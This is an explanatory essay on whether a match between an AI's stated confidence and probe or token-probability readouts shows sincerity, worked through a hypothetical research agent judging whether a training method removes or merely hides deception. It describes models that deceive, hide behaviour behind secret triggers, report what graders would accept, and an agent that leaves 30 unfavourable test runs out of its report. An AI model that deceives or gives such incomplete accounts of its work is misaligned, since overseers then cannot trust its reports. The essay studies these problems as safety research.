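# What agreement between an AI's stated and internal confidence shows about relying on its research

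## What is compared when an AI's stated confidence is checked against its internals?

An AI system's *stated confidence* is how sure it says it is of a claim, in words or numbers. Researchers with access to the system can also estimate its *internal confidence* from its activations (the numbers its layers compute while it processes text) or from the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs. Any procedure that produces such an estimate is a *readout*. The stated and internal confidence *match* on a claim if they are within a chosen tolerance of each other, and a larger gap is a *mismatch*. Comparing them is most useful for claims that people cannot easily check themselves, and research done by AI produces many of these.

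Suppose a laboratory has a language model that deceives its users under some conditions, for example by reporting that it ran a test when it did not. An AI research agent applies a training method, M, to that model, runs experiments on the result, and reports 90% confidence that M removes the deceptive behavior and does not merely hide it. This is hard to verify because a model that has stopped deceiving and a model that now deceives only where nobody tests for it can give identical answers on every test the agent ran. A manager deciding whether to use M on the laboratory's next model may have no quick experiment to distinguish the two, so the decision depends heavily on the agent's stated confidence.

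Such decisions are coming up because AI agents now do a real share of the work in AI laboratories. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects that such a system could also do alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. OpenAI's November update, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that the agents still struggle with research judgment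 and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes.

*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that figure as the own count of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The outside evaluator METR estimated that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes both findings. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

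### Asking for a confidence

Researchers get a model's stated confidence by asking the model how confident it is. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had each model answer a question and score its own answer from 0 (no belief in it) to 10 (full confidence). They then divided the score by ten so that it could be compared with a probability.

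The way a model is asked for its confidence matters. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tried three formats on the same questions. The first asked for a whole number from 0 to 100. The second offered five labels from "certain" to "no idea", which the researchers converted to fixed probabilities. The third let the model answer or pass, with one point for a correct answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. That choice is a rough report of confidence, because if the model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − 2(1 − p) points on average, which is above zero only if p exceeds two thirds.

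The three formats ranked the questions in very different orders, which would be unlikely if they all measured one stable quantity. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, was 0.13 between the numbers and the labels, 0.25 between the labels and the pass decisions, and −0.07 between the numbers and the pass decisions. Of 15,000 numerical answers, 13,121 were 90 or higher, but in more than a quarter of those cases the same model passed when a wrong answer would lose it points. A model that acted on 90% confidence would have answered. The five models in this study were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and came from a single family, so the instability may be milder in the agents that laboratories now use. Still, a report that an AI is 90% confident in method M is incomplete unless it includes the question that produced that figure.

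### Three readouts

The probability of the answer token is the readout closest to the surface. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and before each it computes a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. To use these scores, the researcher poses the claim so that one token settles the answer: "Does M remove the behavior, and not merely hide it? Yes or No." Zhang and colleagues then take the logits of the permitted answers only and convert them to probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results:

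p(Yes) = e^z(Yes) / (e^z(Yes) + e^z(No))

With a logit of 3.2 for "Yes" and 1.0 for "No", p(Yes) is 0.90. On this readout, the model's internal confidence is the probability of the answer it chose. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating this probability as the model's true uncertainty, since it can itself be miscalibrated. It is also a limited guide to honesty, because it measures how likely the model is to write "Yes", and training can change that for reasons unrelated to whether M works.

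When an answer runs to a sentence or more, no single token settles it, and one answer can come in many wordings. *Semantic entropy* handles both problems by measuring how far repeated answers spread out in meaning. The researcher puts the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens; Zhang and colleagues drew five answers per question, Ghosh and colleagues ten. A second model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another, sorts the answers into groups that mean the same thing. Each group c receives a probability p(c), which Zhang and colleagues obtain by adding up the probabilities the model gave to the word sequences in the group. The entropy of the groups is

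H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

and it is zero when every answer has the same meaning. Say the researcher asks the agent ten times what M did to the deceptive behavior. If nine answers amount to "M removed it" and one to "M hid it", and each group's probability is simply its share of the answers, H is 0.33. An even split gives 0.69.

Comparing entropies between studies requires checking the formula first. Zhang and colleagues print an approximation that averages −ln p(c) over the groups without giving larger groups more weight. Taken literally, it gives 1.20 for the nine-to-one split and 0.69 for the even one, although entropy should be higher for the even split. Entropy also isn't on a scale from 0 to 1, so it can't be subtracted from a stated confidence of 90%. Zhang and colleagues ask only whether low entropy goes along with high stated confidence. The share of answers in the largest group, 0.9 in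 the nine-to-one example, is a simple substitute that can be subtracted. Ghosh and colleagues class this whole method as behavioral because it needs only the model's outputs, while Zhang and colleagues use it as their internal measure. It counts as a readout here because it estimates the model's distribution over answers without relying on what the model says about its own certainty.

A *probe* goes further inside. It is a small classifier or regression that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some label, and in its linear form it computes

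internal confidence = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here h is the hidden state, the list of numbers (often thousands) that one layer of the model computes at one token. The weights w are a list of the same length, and b is a single number added to w·h. The product w·h is the sum of each entry of h multiplied by its weight, and the sigmoid converts the total, w·h + b, to a number between 0 and 1. For a toy hidden state of three numbers, h = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), with w = (0.8, −0.5, 0.4) and b = −0.1, the total is 1.6 + 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 2.2, and the probe returns 0.90.

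Only h comes from the model under study. The researchers fit w and b to labelled examples. Ghosh and colleagues gathered 500 questions for each pair of model and task set, ran each prompt through the model once, and recorded h at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They then used logistic regression to find the w and b that made the known labels in the training portion most probable. They tested the probe on the remaining questions, which had not been used to fit it.

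For a check on sincerity, h must be recorded before the model starts writing its answer. Otherwise a probe could return 0.90 by copying the words "90% confident" from the answer, and the match would be worthless. An early version of Ghosh and colleagues' software kept recording while the model wrote, so the tokens of the answer leaked into h. They corrected the fault and added a test for it.

The comparison also depends on what the probe was trained to predict. The probes in this study predicted whether a model's ten sampled answers would vary more in meaning than was usual for that set of questions. Such a probe estimates how consistently the model will answer, not how likely an answer is to be right. Training a probe for correctness requires questions whose answers people already know, and there are few settled cases of whether a training method removes deception or hides it. A researcher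 would probably have to train the probe on easier questions and hope that it also works on this one.

Even when a probe predicts its label well, its accuracy may depend little on the model's internals. Ghosh and colleagues built a classifier that used only the words of the question. In 9 of 11 settings that tested factual recall, it matched or beat the probe at the first layer where the probe became informative. In those cases, the probe may have picked up how hard the questions look, which can be learned from the text alone.

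### Three relations that go by the name of agreement

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three things it can mean for an AI's stated confidence to agree with a readout from its internals.

The two confidences may rise and fall together, a relation called association, which is measured with a correlation. Suppose an AI states 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 for three claims while the readout gives 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. The correlation is perfect, yet the two figures are always at least 0.35 apart. Whether they match depends on a separate relation, how close they are in value. Even a close match can be uninformative, because if both figures stay around 0.9 whatever the claim, neither helps anyone tell a strong claim from a weak one. A third relation, calibration, compares confidence with how often claims are true. A confidence is calibrated if claims given a confidence of x turn out true in a share x of cases.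 Zhang and colleagues found that these relations did not always occur together in practice, with an average question-level correlation of only 0.135 between stated and internal confidence on tasks with fixed answer options.

An AI's stated and internal confidence can match exactly even when both are badly calibrated. Suppose the research agent has made 100 claims about training methods, and people later determined whether each one was true.

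| Claims | Stated confidence | Internal confidence | Turned out true | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 30 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 20 | 0.40 |

The correlation between the two confidences is 1 and the distance between them is 0, so they match on every claim however strict the tolerance. Both exceed the share of true claims by 0.30 in each row. The usual summary of such gaps is the *expected calibration error*, which groups claims into bins by confidence and averages the gap between each bin's average confidence and its share of true claims, weighting each bin by its number of claims. Here it is 0.30 for both confidences. If the claim about M belongs in the first row, only 60% of the claims in the same row as the manager's "90%" were true, and the manager can't tell this from the readout.

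The table also shows that the agent's confident claims were true more often than its hesitant ones. *Discrimination* is how well a confidence signal ranks true claims above false ones. If one true and one false claim are drawn at random from the hundred, the true one has the higher confidence 60% of the time, counting a tie as half. Guessing would give 50%. An agent that put 0.50 on all hundred claims would have perfect calibration, since half of them were true, but no discrimination.

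This is close to what Ghosh and colleagues saw in real models. They had all three of their signals for 842 questions, and adjusted the signals to fit earlier results. On these questions, stated confidence was better calibrated than agreement among sampled answers, with an error of 0.037 against 0.070. Its error was low because, after adjustment, it stayed near the average accuracy, which was only 28%. Sampling separated right answers from wrong ones about twice as well, as measured by how much the share of correct answers differed between confidence levels.

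For the single claim about M, closeness is the only one of these relations that anyone can observe. The agent states 0.90 and a probe gives 0.84, which match at a tolerance of 0.10 but not at 0.05. Correlation, calibration and discrimination can only be measured across many claims, so they have to come from the agent's record on other questions, and the manager has to judge whether those questions resemble this one.

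### Sincere, correct and wise

*Sincerity* means that the AI states the confidence it actually has, whether or not that confidence is warranted. *Correctness* means that the claim is true. If M only hides the deceptive behavior, the agent's claim is incorrect, but the agent was still sincere if it really had 90% confidence in the claim. One such error also does not prove that the agent is badly calibrated, because a perfectly calibrated agent is wrong about one in ten of the claims it makes with 90% confidence.

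The same separation appears, for plain assertions without degrees of confidence, in Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*. Their terms concern every statement S that a system might make:

- An AI is honest if, whenever it states S, it believes S.
- An AI is truthful if, whenever it states S, S is true.
- An AI is undeluded if, whenever it believes S, S is true.

An honest AI believes everything it states. If it is also free from delusion, everything it believes is true, so it is truthful. An honest AI can still make false statements if its beliefs are false. Sincerity about confidence extends honesty to degrees of belief. Comparing an AI's stated confidence with its internal confidence therefore gives evidence about whether it says what it believes, but not about whether its beliefs are true.

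Evans and colleagues doubted that honesty alone is a good standard for AI, and two of their reasons apply to the research agent. If training rewards a system both for honesty and for making some false statement, the system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the statement. So an agent whose training favored reports of success could become sincerely sure that M works. They also point out that a company's spokesperson may believe what she says while her colleagues know it is false. Similarly, an AI research system can consist of many agents, and the one that writes the final report may never have received the results of another agent's failed experiment.

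One cautious approach is to ascribe to an AI the beliefs that best predict what it does in situations where it acts competently, and that correspond naturally to the computations behind its behavior. By that standard, a token probability, an entropy or a probe's output is evidence about the AI's confidence, not the confidence itself. Even when all three indicate 90% confidence, it is still an inference that the AI has 90% confidence.

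*Research judgment* is the skill of choosing questions, weighing evidence, noticing what is missing and deciding what a result justifies. In the example, an agent with this skill would realize that its test prompts closely resembled the prompts M had trained on, so a hidden behavior had little chance to appear. An agent without it can still be sincere about the 90%, and even well calibrated on the kinds of question that people have been able to score.

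### Relying on one conclusion or on nearly everything

*Deference* is acting on an AI's conclusion without checking it independently. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, it mainly means having AIs do virtually all of the work of building more capable and better aligned successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. The essay describes a spectrum of trust. At one end, people treat an AI as a possible adversary and keep safeguards that would hold even if it were one. At the other, they trust it for everything and would be in trouble if it were seriously misaligned. Partial deference, in which AIs handle some domains and people do the work in others, falls in between. So does deference task by task, which Redwood Research expects to become important well before full deference.

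A manager who adopts M on the agent's word defers to it on one conclusion. Other people can keep monitoring the next model for deception, and the laboratory can drop M if the behavior returns. Handing over nearly all decisions requires much more of the AI, including good judgment in areas where feedback is poor or absent. The agent would then also decide which methods to try, what counts as a warning sign, and whether to reopen the question of M. Most of those decisions don't come with a stated confidence that could be compared with an internal readout.

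## When does a match show that the AI is sincere?

The research agent's stated 90% for M and the probe's reading of 0.84 match at a tolerance of 0.10. This supports the agent's sincerity only if the probe tracks what the agent believes, including about hidden behavior in another model, and if nothing except sincerity would make the numbers match. For example, a probe trained to predict the number the agent is about to write would read about 0.90 whether the agent is sincere or lying.

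### Four criteria for a belief

One established way to find out what a person believes is to pay her for forecasts by the Brier score. She gets 1 − (1 − x)² dollars for announcing probability x of something that turns out true and 1 − x² dollars if it turns out false, so she earns most, on average, by announcing the probability she really holds. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a language model can't receive the money and might not care about it. They propose looking inside the model for a representation that marks claims as true or false, or with some degree of confidence, and that the model uses to work out what to write. Their criteria for calling such a representation belief-like are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, all of which come in degrees.

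*Accuracy* means that the readings are mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore exclude contested questions, such as whether string theory is the right account of quantum gravity. Whether M removes deception or hides it is also contested, so the probe's accuracy has to be established on other questions. On settled questions, though, many other properties coincide with truth, such as being true and easy to verify online. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes by Azaria and Mitchell that had scored above 80% on common facts stated without negations. When they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had some training on other negated sentences, so the probes had picked up something other than truth.

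*Coherence* requires the readings to obey the rules of probability and to stay the same when someone rewords a claim. It can be tested without knowing the truth. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so the readings for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. The manager can therefore check coherence, unlike accuracy, on the claim about M itself. Suppose the probe returns 0.84 for "M removes the behavior" and 0.55 for "M hides the behavior without removing it". These claims can't both be true, so their readings should add up to at most 1. They add up to 1.39, so 0.84 isn't a probability the agent assigns to anything, and its closeness to 0.90 is a coincidence.

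The stated figure can fail the same test. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites research by Freedman and Toni which suggests that models can't report confidence that satisfies the basic axioms of probability. If the agent's stated figures for "removes" and "hides" add up to 1.39, it may have no single confidence to be sincere about. Most benchmarks would miss this kind of instability because, as Ghosh and colleagues note, they elicit confidence with only one prompt template. But passing the test isn't enough to identify a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that many other properties are coherent too, including being something that most Westerners believe.

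*Uniformity* means that the same way of decoding works across subjects. The manager depends on it heavily because she has to apply a probe developed on questions with known answers to a question without one. The evidence on uniformity is discouraging but weak. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Marks and Tegmark in which the direction that separated activations for true statements from those for false ones differed even between affirmative and negated statements about cities. The nearest available test for the claim about M would use settled claims about training methods, such as past cases in which a model seemed to have lost a skill and later experiments showed whether it had. A probe that works on capitals and penguins but fails on these cases gives the manager no evidence about M.

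*Use* requires the model to draw on the representation as it would draw on a belief. Researchers can test this by altering the representation and watching what the model does. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity, and the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was relying on the representation. With the research agent, they could push its representation of "M removes the behavior" toward falsity and see whether it starts to propose further tests of M. An accurate probe can fail this test, because information can be present in a model's activations without affecting what the model does. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) distinguishes the presence of information from its effect on behavior in experiments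 where a probe detected that a computation was running on corrupted input, and it stresses that being able to read such a state does not entail being able to predict behavior.

A test of use can establish that the AI has a belief for its statement to agree or disagree with. It can't distinguish honest agents from dishonest ones by itself, and isn't meant to. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that a model trying to deceive people would also do better with more true beliefs.

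### What the probe learned to predict

A probe returns an estimate of its training label, and researchers have used quite different labels under the name of confidence.

| Training label | What the probe estimates | What a match with a stated 90% suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model's answer was correct | The chance that an answer given in this internal state is correct | The statement fits the model's record in similar states |
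| How often the model answers the question correctly over many attempts | The model's success rate on the question | The statement fits the model's skill at this question |
| The confidence the model stated | The number the model is about to write | Almost nothing about sincerity |

A probe trained to predict correctness or success rate gets its labels from an answer key, not from evidence of what the model believes. It can predict the model's reliability better than the model can, since researchers fitted it to outcomes that the model may never have seen. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a correctness probe on a forecasting model had a calibration error of 0.044 over 3,020 sampled forecasts, against 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. Forecasts that the model stated at 0.93 were correct 70% of the time. A match with such a probe shows sincerity only if the model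 forms its own confidence from the same signal that the probe reads. That may be true, but the probe's good calibration doesn't establish it.

A success rate is also hard to define for the claim about M. A model that samples its answers to a trivia question may be right on 30 of 50 attempts. But M either removes the behavior or doesn't, so an agent that reaches the same conclusion on every attempt has a success rate of 0 or 1, however confident it is.

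A probe trained on stated confidence agrees with the statement almost automatically. If the agent believes 60% but lies and says 90%, a good probe of this kind returns about 0.90, because it was trained to predict the statement. Such a probe is still useful for other purposes, such as locating where in the network a model prepares its report. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) used 3,000 trivia questions to fit one probe for correctness and another for stated confidence at each position and layer it examined. A laboratory that reports a match should ideally follow that design and publish which of the two probes produced the match.

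A match can also arise without the model's confidence playing any part. The wording of a question may give away its difficulty, as it did for the classifier that Ghosh and colleagues built from words alone. This doesn't always happen. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) gave a classifier 202 features of the question and answer text, such as word frequencies and lengths, and its discrimination was between 0.56 and 0.59, where 0.50 is guessing. Testing a text-only classifier is an easy control to run, and a match means little without it. Habit can produce a match too, because an agent that says 90% about nearly everything will match any probe that happens to read high on the claim in question.

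Developers can also train a model to produce the match. The method in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) fine-tunes reasoning models to state a probe's calibrated score. This may well give users better confidence estimates, but the model's stated confidence then matches the probe's score because of that training. In general, a match is weaker evidence of sincerity when training rewards it, since an AI can learn to produce the match without reporting what it believes.

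### Two signals in the same activations

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, directly compared the signal for success with the signal for stated confidence. They studied the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on four question sets covering mathematics, broad knowledge, trivia and truthfulness. One prompt asked the model only to solve the problem, another asked it only to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it could solve the problem, and a joint prompt asked it to do both.

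Miao and Ungar fitted a ridge regression, a linear probe with a penalty on large weights, to predict from the solving prompt the share of 50 attempts that the model got right. They fitted another to predict from the rating prompt the confidence that the model stated. On held-out questions, the success probe explained up to 55% of the variance in its label and the stated-confidence probe up to 85%. Miao and Ungar then measured the cosine similarity between the two probes' weights, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It stayed below 0.04 at every layer in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. They conclude that the model "knows" when it is likely to be wrong and that the process that generates its text fails to use this knowledge. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) also interprets their result as a failure to read out a signal that exists.

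That conclusion is in tension with the use criterion. If the model doesn't use the success signal when it states a confidence, we need other evidence that the signal is its belief, such as evidence that it guides how long the model works on a problem or whether it answers at all. Without that, the result could equally mean that researchers can predict the model's success from its activations while the model has no belief about whether it will succeed. Miao and Ungar did intervene on the model, but they did so by adding or subtracting the direction for stated confidence, which moved Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence on mathematics from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%. So this direction helps control what the model says, but it would presumably do the same when the model lies.

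The cosine itself shows less than it seems to. Two probes with weights at right angles can give identical readings. Take a toy hidden state of two numbers that always happen to be equal, such as (0.9, 0.9) on one question and (0.4, 0.4) on another. A probe with weights (1, 0) reads the first number and a probe with weights (0, 1) reads the second. Their cosine is 0, yet they agree on every question. In general, the covariance of two readings is

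Cov(w₁·h, w₂·h) = w₁ᵀ Σ w₂

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. Right angles between w₁ and w₂ make this zero if the entries of h vary independently and by equal amounts, which a network's activations rarely do. Small cosines are also common in large spaces. Two random directions among 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4000, or 0.016 in size. And the two probes that Miao and Ungar compared came from different prompts, so they hadn't even learned from the same activations.

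Besides the cosine, Miao and Ungar ran further tests on matched activations, using ten directions for each signal instead of one. In the most informative test, they looked for the strongest correlation between any combination of success readings and any combination of stated-confidence readings. It was 0.40 at one layer and between 0.23 and 0.36 at most others. When they removed all ten success directions, the stated-confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explained variance. Removing the stated-confidence directions had a larger effect on the success probe, which kept 72% to 96%. The correlations and removals, rather than the cosine, support the conclusion that the two signals are weakly related in these models.

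*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found a closer link between stated and internal confidence than Miao and Ungar did. Activations at the last token before the answer explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in a confidence computed from token probabilities. The two measures overlapped only partly, and the paper treats both as incomplete readings of one richer internal state. This finding is compatible with Miao and Ungar's because a token probability isn't a success rate. The same activations separated right from wrong answers only modestly, at 0.59.

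The relation between the signals also changed with the task. For each prompt, Miao and Ungar took the model's average activation on questions where it stated high confidence and subtracted the average where it stated low confidence. This gave a direction for stated confidence, and they computed one for accuracy in the same way. When the model only rated its confidence, the two directions had a cosine of up to +0.26. Under the joint prompt, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, meaning that the direction of higher stated confidence pointed partly toward lower accuracy. They call this *reasoning contamination* and suggest that the model mistakes the effort of a hard problem for engagement with it.

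The explanation fits their own set-up poorly. They recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, and the joint prompt asks for the rating before the solution, so the model hadn't written any reasoning yet. At most, the reversal shows what happens when a model is about to solve a problem as well as rate it. It still matters for the research agent, which states its 90% in the middle of a long piece of work, not in response to a request for a rating alone. A laboratory should fit and test its probe under the conditions in which the agent reports. We don't know whether the agent's activations would show a similar reversal, since the models studied had 7 to 8 billion parameters and answered short questions.

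### Confidence as willingness to commit

When an AI says 90%, a listener takes it to mean that the claim has a 90% chance of being true. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether models use the number that way. In the first phase, a model answered a question and then, in a separate step, rated its confidence in the answer, without being told what would follow. In the second phase, the model saw its answer again and decided whether to commit to it or abstain. If it committed, a fictitious user would see the answer; if it abstained, the user would see "I don't know". Kumaran tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemma 4 31B and four reasoning models, on question sets that ranged from simple facts to expert problems.

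Kumaran then compared how well stated confidence predicted whether a model would answer or abstain with how well it predicted whether the answer was right. Both scores run from 0.50 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, stated confidence scored an average of 0.16 higher for the decision to answer than for correctness. In the four models that don't reason at length before answering, the average difference for token probabilities was 0.015, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

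Stated confidence could predict abstention better than it predicts correctness for a purely mechanical reason. If a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below some threshold, its confidence will predict abstention almost perfectly, even if that confidence is an honest but noisy estimate of the truth. To rule this out, Kumaran removed from the stated confidence everything that a linear fit could predict from the token probability, which stood in for the model's evidence about the answer. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median of 0.64 in the four non-reasoning models, but it separated right from wrong answers no better than chance, at 0.49.

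This shows that stated confidence contains something besides evidence about the answer, but not that the model is reporting something other than its belief. Suppose a model mistakenly thinks an answer is very likely right, says so, and later commits to it. The mistake raises both its rating and its chance of committing, but is unrelated to whether the answer is correct. The leftover part of stated confidence would then behave as Kumaran observed. He allows for a reading of this kind, noting that a subjective estimate needn't be well calibrated to count as confidence and that stated confidence still separates right from wrong answers better than chance. For reasoning models, the token probability is also a weaker stand-in, and stated confidence was the better guide to correctness in four of seven comparisons.

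If an AI's beliefs are the ones that best predict what it does, then stating high confidence in an answer and later standing by it is some evidence that the AI is sincere. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests how well attributed beliefs predict what models do in decision problems, and finds that the probabilities models state are relatively good measurements of belief, especially in highly capable models.

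An agent's willingness to commit depends on what it gains by committing as well as on what it believes. An agent whose training favored reports of success might be willing to commit to M when it believes M has a 60% chance of working. If it expresses that willingness as "90%", and the readout also tracks willingness, the two will match, but the manager will still mistake 90% for the agent's estimate of the chance that M works.

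Kumaran's probes suggest that a researcher who looks for "internal confidence" just after a model's answer is likely to find its readiness to commit to that answer first, because that signal is stronger than the one for correctness. He recorded Gemma 4's activations at that position, before the model saw any mention of abstaining. A probe for whether it would later abstain reached 0.94, and one for correctness only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the decision signal appeared only once the model had answered. The model may also use this signal, since its rate of abstention changed when Kumaran steered it along the part of the stated-confidence direction that token probabilities didn't share.

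### Saying what evaluators would judge true

People train AI systems by giving feedback on their answers, but that feedback can reflect only what people are able to judge. In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues called the resulting problem *eliciting latent knowledge*. The problem is how to train a capable AI to report honestly what it knows, including things that the people asking can't observe. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent the world as a diagram of variables that cause one another, and an agent's beliefs as its own version of that diagram. The agent is honest if it gives the most probable answer according to its own version.

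Friedl and colleagues give one example of an agent that learns to say whether code is correct. A human engineer supplies the training labels, all of which are right. The agent may have learned to report whether code is correct, or to report what the engineer would say. Both policies score perfectly in training, but they give different answers when the agent later sees code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. The researchers call an agent with the second policy an *evaluation simulator*.

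Two theorems describe when training can produce an evaluation simulator, an agent that gives the answer its evaluators believe. If the evaluators make mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally is a simulator, because the feedback rewards matching the evaluators' beliefs. If the evaluators are perfect in training but would err somewhere outside it, training may still produce a simulator. In training, the same behavior is optimal whether the agent's goal is to give the true answer or the answer the evaluator believes, so a method that looks only at performance can't favor one goal over the other. The second theorem shows that honesty isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't give a probability, and some features of real training might make honesty likely anyway.

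The research agent is closer to the case with mistakes. Suppose the people who graded its earlier reports tended to accept that a behavior was gone whenever no test detected it. They would make predictable errors when a method had only hidden the behavior.

Friedl and colleagues' theorems cover only plain assertions, but the same incentive applies to reported probabilities. Suppose the agent believes there is a 60% chance that M removes the behavior and a 90% chance that graders will decide that it does, and that developers reward it by the Brier score, using the graders' verdict in place of the truth. Reporting 0.90 earns 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.91 on average. Reporting its real confidence, 0.60, earns 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.82. The agent therefore does best by reporting its honest forecast of the graders' verdict instead of its confidence that M removes the behavior.

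The theorem doesn't cover probes, because it applies to training that depends only on how the agent behaves. Two agents that give identical answers can have different activations, so a probe could in principle tell them apart. Friedl and colleagues name feedback from interpretability methods as a direction for future work.

But fitting the probe to human labels brings back the same ambiguity. On code that the engineer labels correctly, a direction for "this code is correct" and a direction for "the engineer would call this correct" predict the labels equally well, so the data don't determine which one the regression finds. If it finds the second, the probe on the claim about M will return roughly the chance that people would be convinced, 0.90, and an evaluation simulator will state 90%. The stated and probed confidence will match even though the agent's real confidence is 60%. Training the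 probe only for coherence, without human labels, doesn't solve this, because an evaluator's opinions can be coherent too.

Researchers can test whether a probe tracks the truth or human judgment by using cases where the two differ and they know the truth independently. For instance, they could train a model to hide a deceptive behavior behind a trigger phrase, keep the phrase secret, and ask the agent about that model after giving it evidence from which it could work out the secret. Graders who saw only tests without the trigger phrase would say the behavior was gone. If the probe matches the facts rather than the graders' judgment in such cases, there is some reason to trust it on the claim about M. Without such a test, the probe may be tracking the graders' opinion, even if it is accurate on ordinary questions.

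### More to sincerity than an indicator

All of this treats sincerity as useful because it lets a listener learn what the speaker believes. The philosopher Richard Moran rejects this view of human testimony. If it were right, he argues, direct access to a speaker's mind would be at least as useful to us as an honest statement, because it would avoid the risks of speech. In his view, a listener relies on the speaker as a person who acts by telling them something and expresses a belief to them in particular. Someone could learn your opinion from a brain scan without you telling them anything.

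By that standard, even a perfect readout would show only that the agent has 90% confidence in M, not that it has the kind of relationship with the manager that lets her hold it to its report. Whether an AI can have that kind of relationship at all is a further question. An indicator is enough if the manager only wants to predict whether the agent's number reflects its internal state. It is less adequate for the rest of the report, where she depends on the agent's choice of what to tell her.

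Suppose the agent ran 400 test prompts and set aside 30 because it judged the translations faulty. In 9 of those 30, the deceptive behavior came back. The agent decided that the bad translations explained this and kept its confidence at 90%. Its report gives the 90% and describes 370 clean tests. The figure is sincere and matches the probe's reading, but the manager would have wanted to know about the other 30 prompts before she relied on M. The comparison covered only the 90% figure, and nobody had asked the agent whether it left anything out.

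## Does a match make the conclusion more likely to be correct?

The agent that set aside 30 test prompts was sincere when it said it was 90% confident, but it may well have been wrong to be that confident. So a manager who is satisfied that the agent means what it says still has to decide whether to be as confident as it is.

People face the same decision when they learn from another person's word, which philosophers call *testimony*. To judge a speaker trustworthy, a listener typically has to judge her both competent and sincere (Waterman and Tebben, 2016). A match is evidence of the agent's sincerity, but it makes the conclusion about M more likely to be correct only to the extent that the agent is also competent.

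### What a listener needs to know about a speaker

Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, defines trustworthiness as the property of a speaker that lets a listener infer P from her assertion of it. As a first approximation, a speaker is trustworthy about P on some occasion if P would be true were she to assert it then. Fricker rejects the weaker condition that either the speaker doesn't assert P or P is true, because it holds whenever P is true, whatever the speaker is like. A listener could therefore know that the condition holds without knowing anything about her.

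The manager therefore needs facts about the agent, such as how often its earlier claims about training methods were correct. Its sincerity is one such fact, but a sincere agent can still be wrong about M.

The manager should look for positive reasons to think the AI reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a dispute over whether listeners need such reasons to believe a speaker. Reductionists say they do, while non-reductionists hold that we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason for doubt. One argument for trust by default goes back to Thomas Reid and rests on a natural human disposition to tell the truth. Even if that argument works between people, it doesn't obviously extend to a system that got its dispositions from training.

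Those reasons also have to be about the same subject as the conclusion. Your friends are probably very reliable about what music they like and less so about politics. Similarly, an agent's excellent record at fixing software bugs is only weak evidence that its claims about hidden deception are correct.

### From the statement to the credence, and from the credence to the claim

Philosophers have a formula for complete trust in someone's opinion. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, adapts a term from work by Gaifman in 1988 and calls a person an *expert* for you if you would adopt whatever degree of belief, or *credence*, you learned that she had:

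P(A | the expert's credence in A is x) = x

If your weather forecaster has a credence of 0.60 in rain, and that is all you have to go on, yours becomes 0.60 too.

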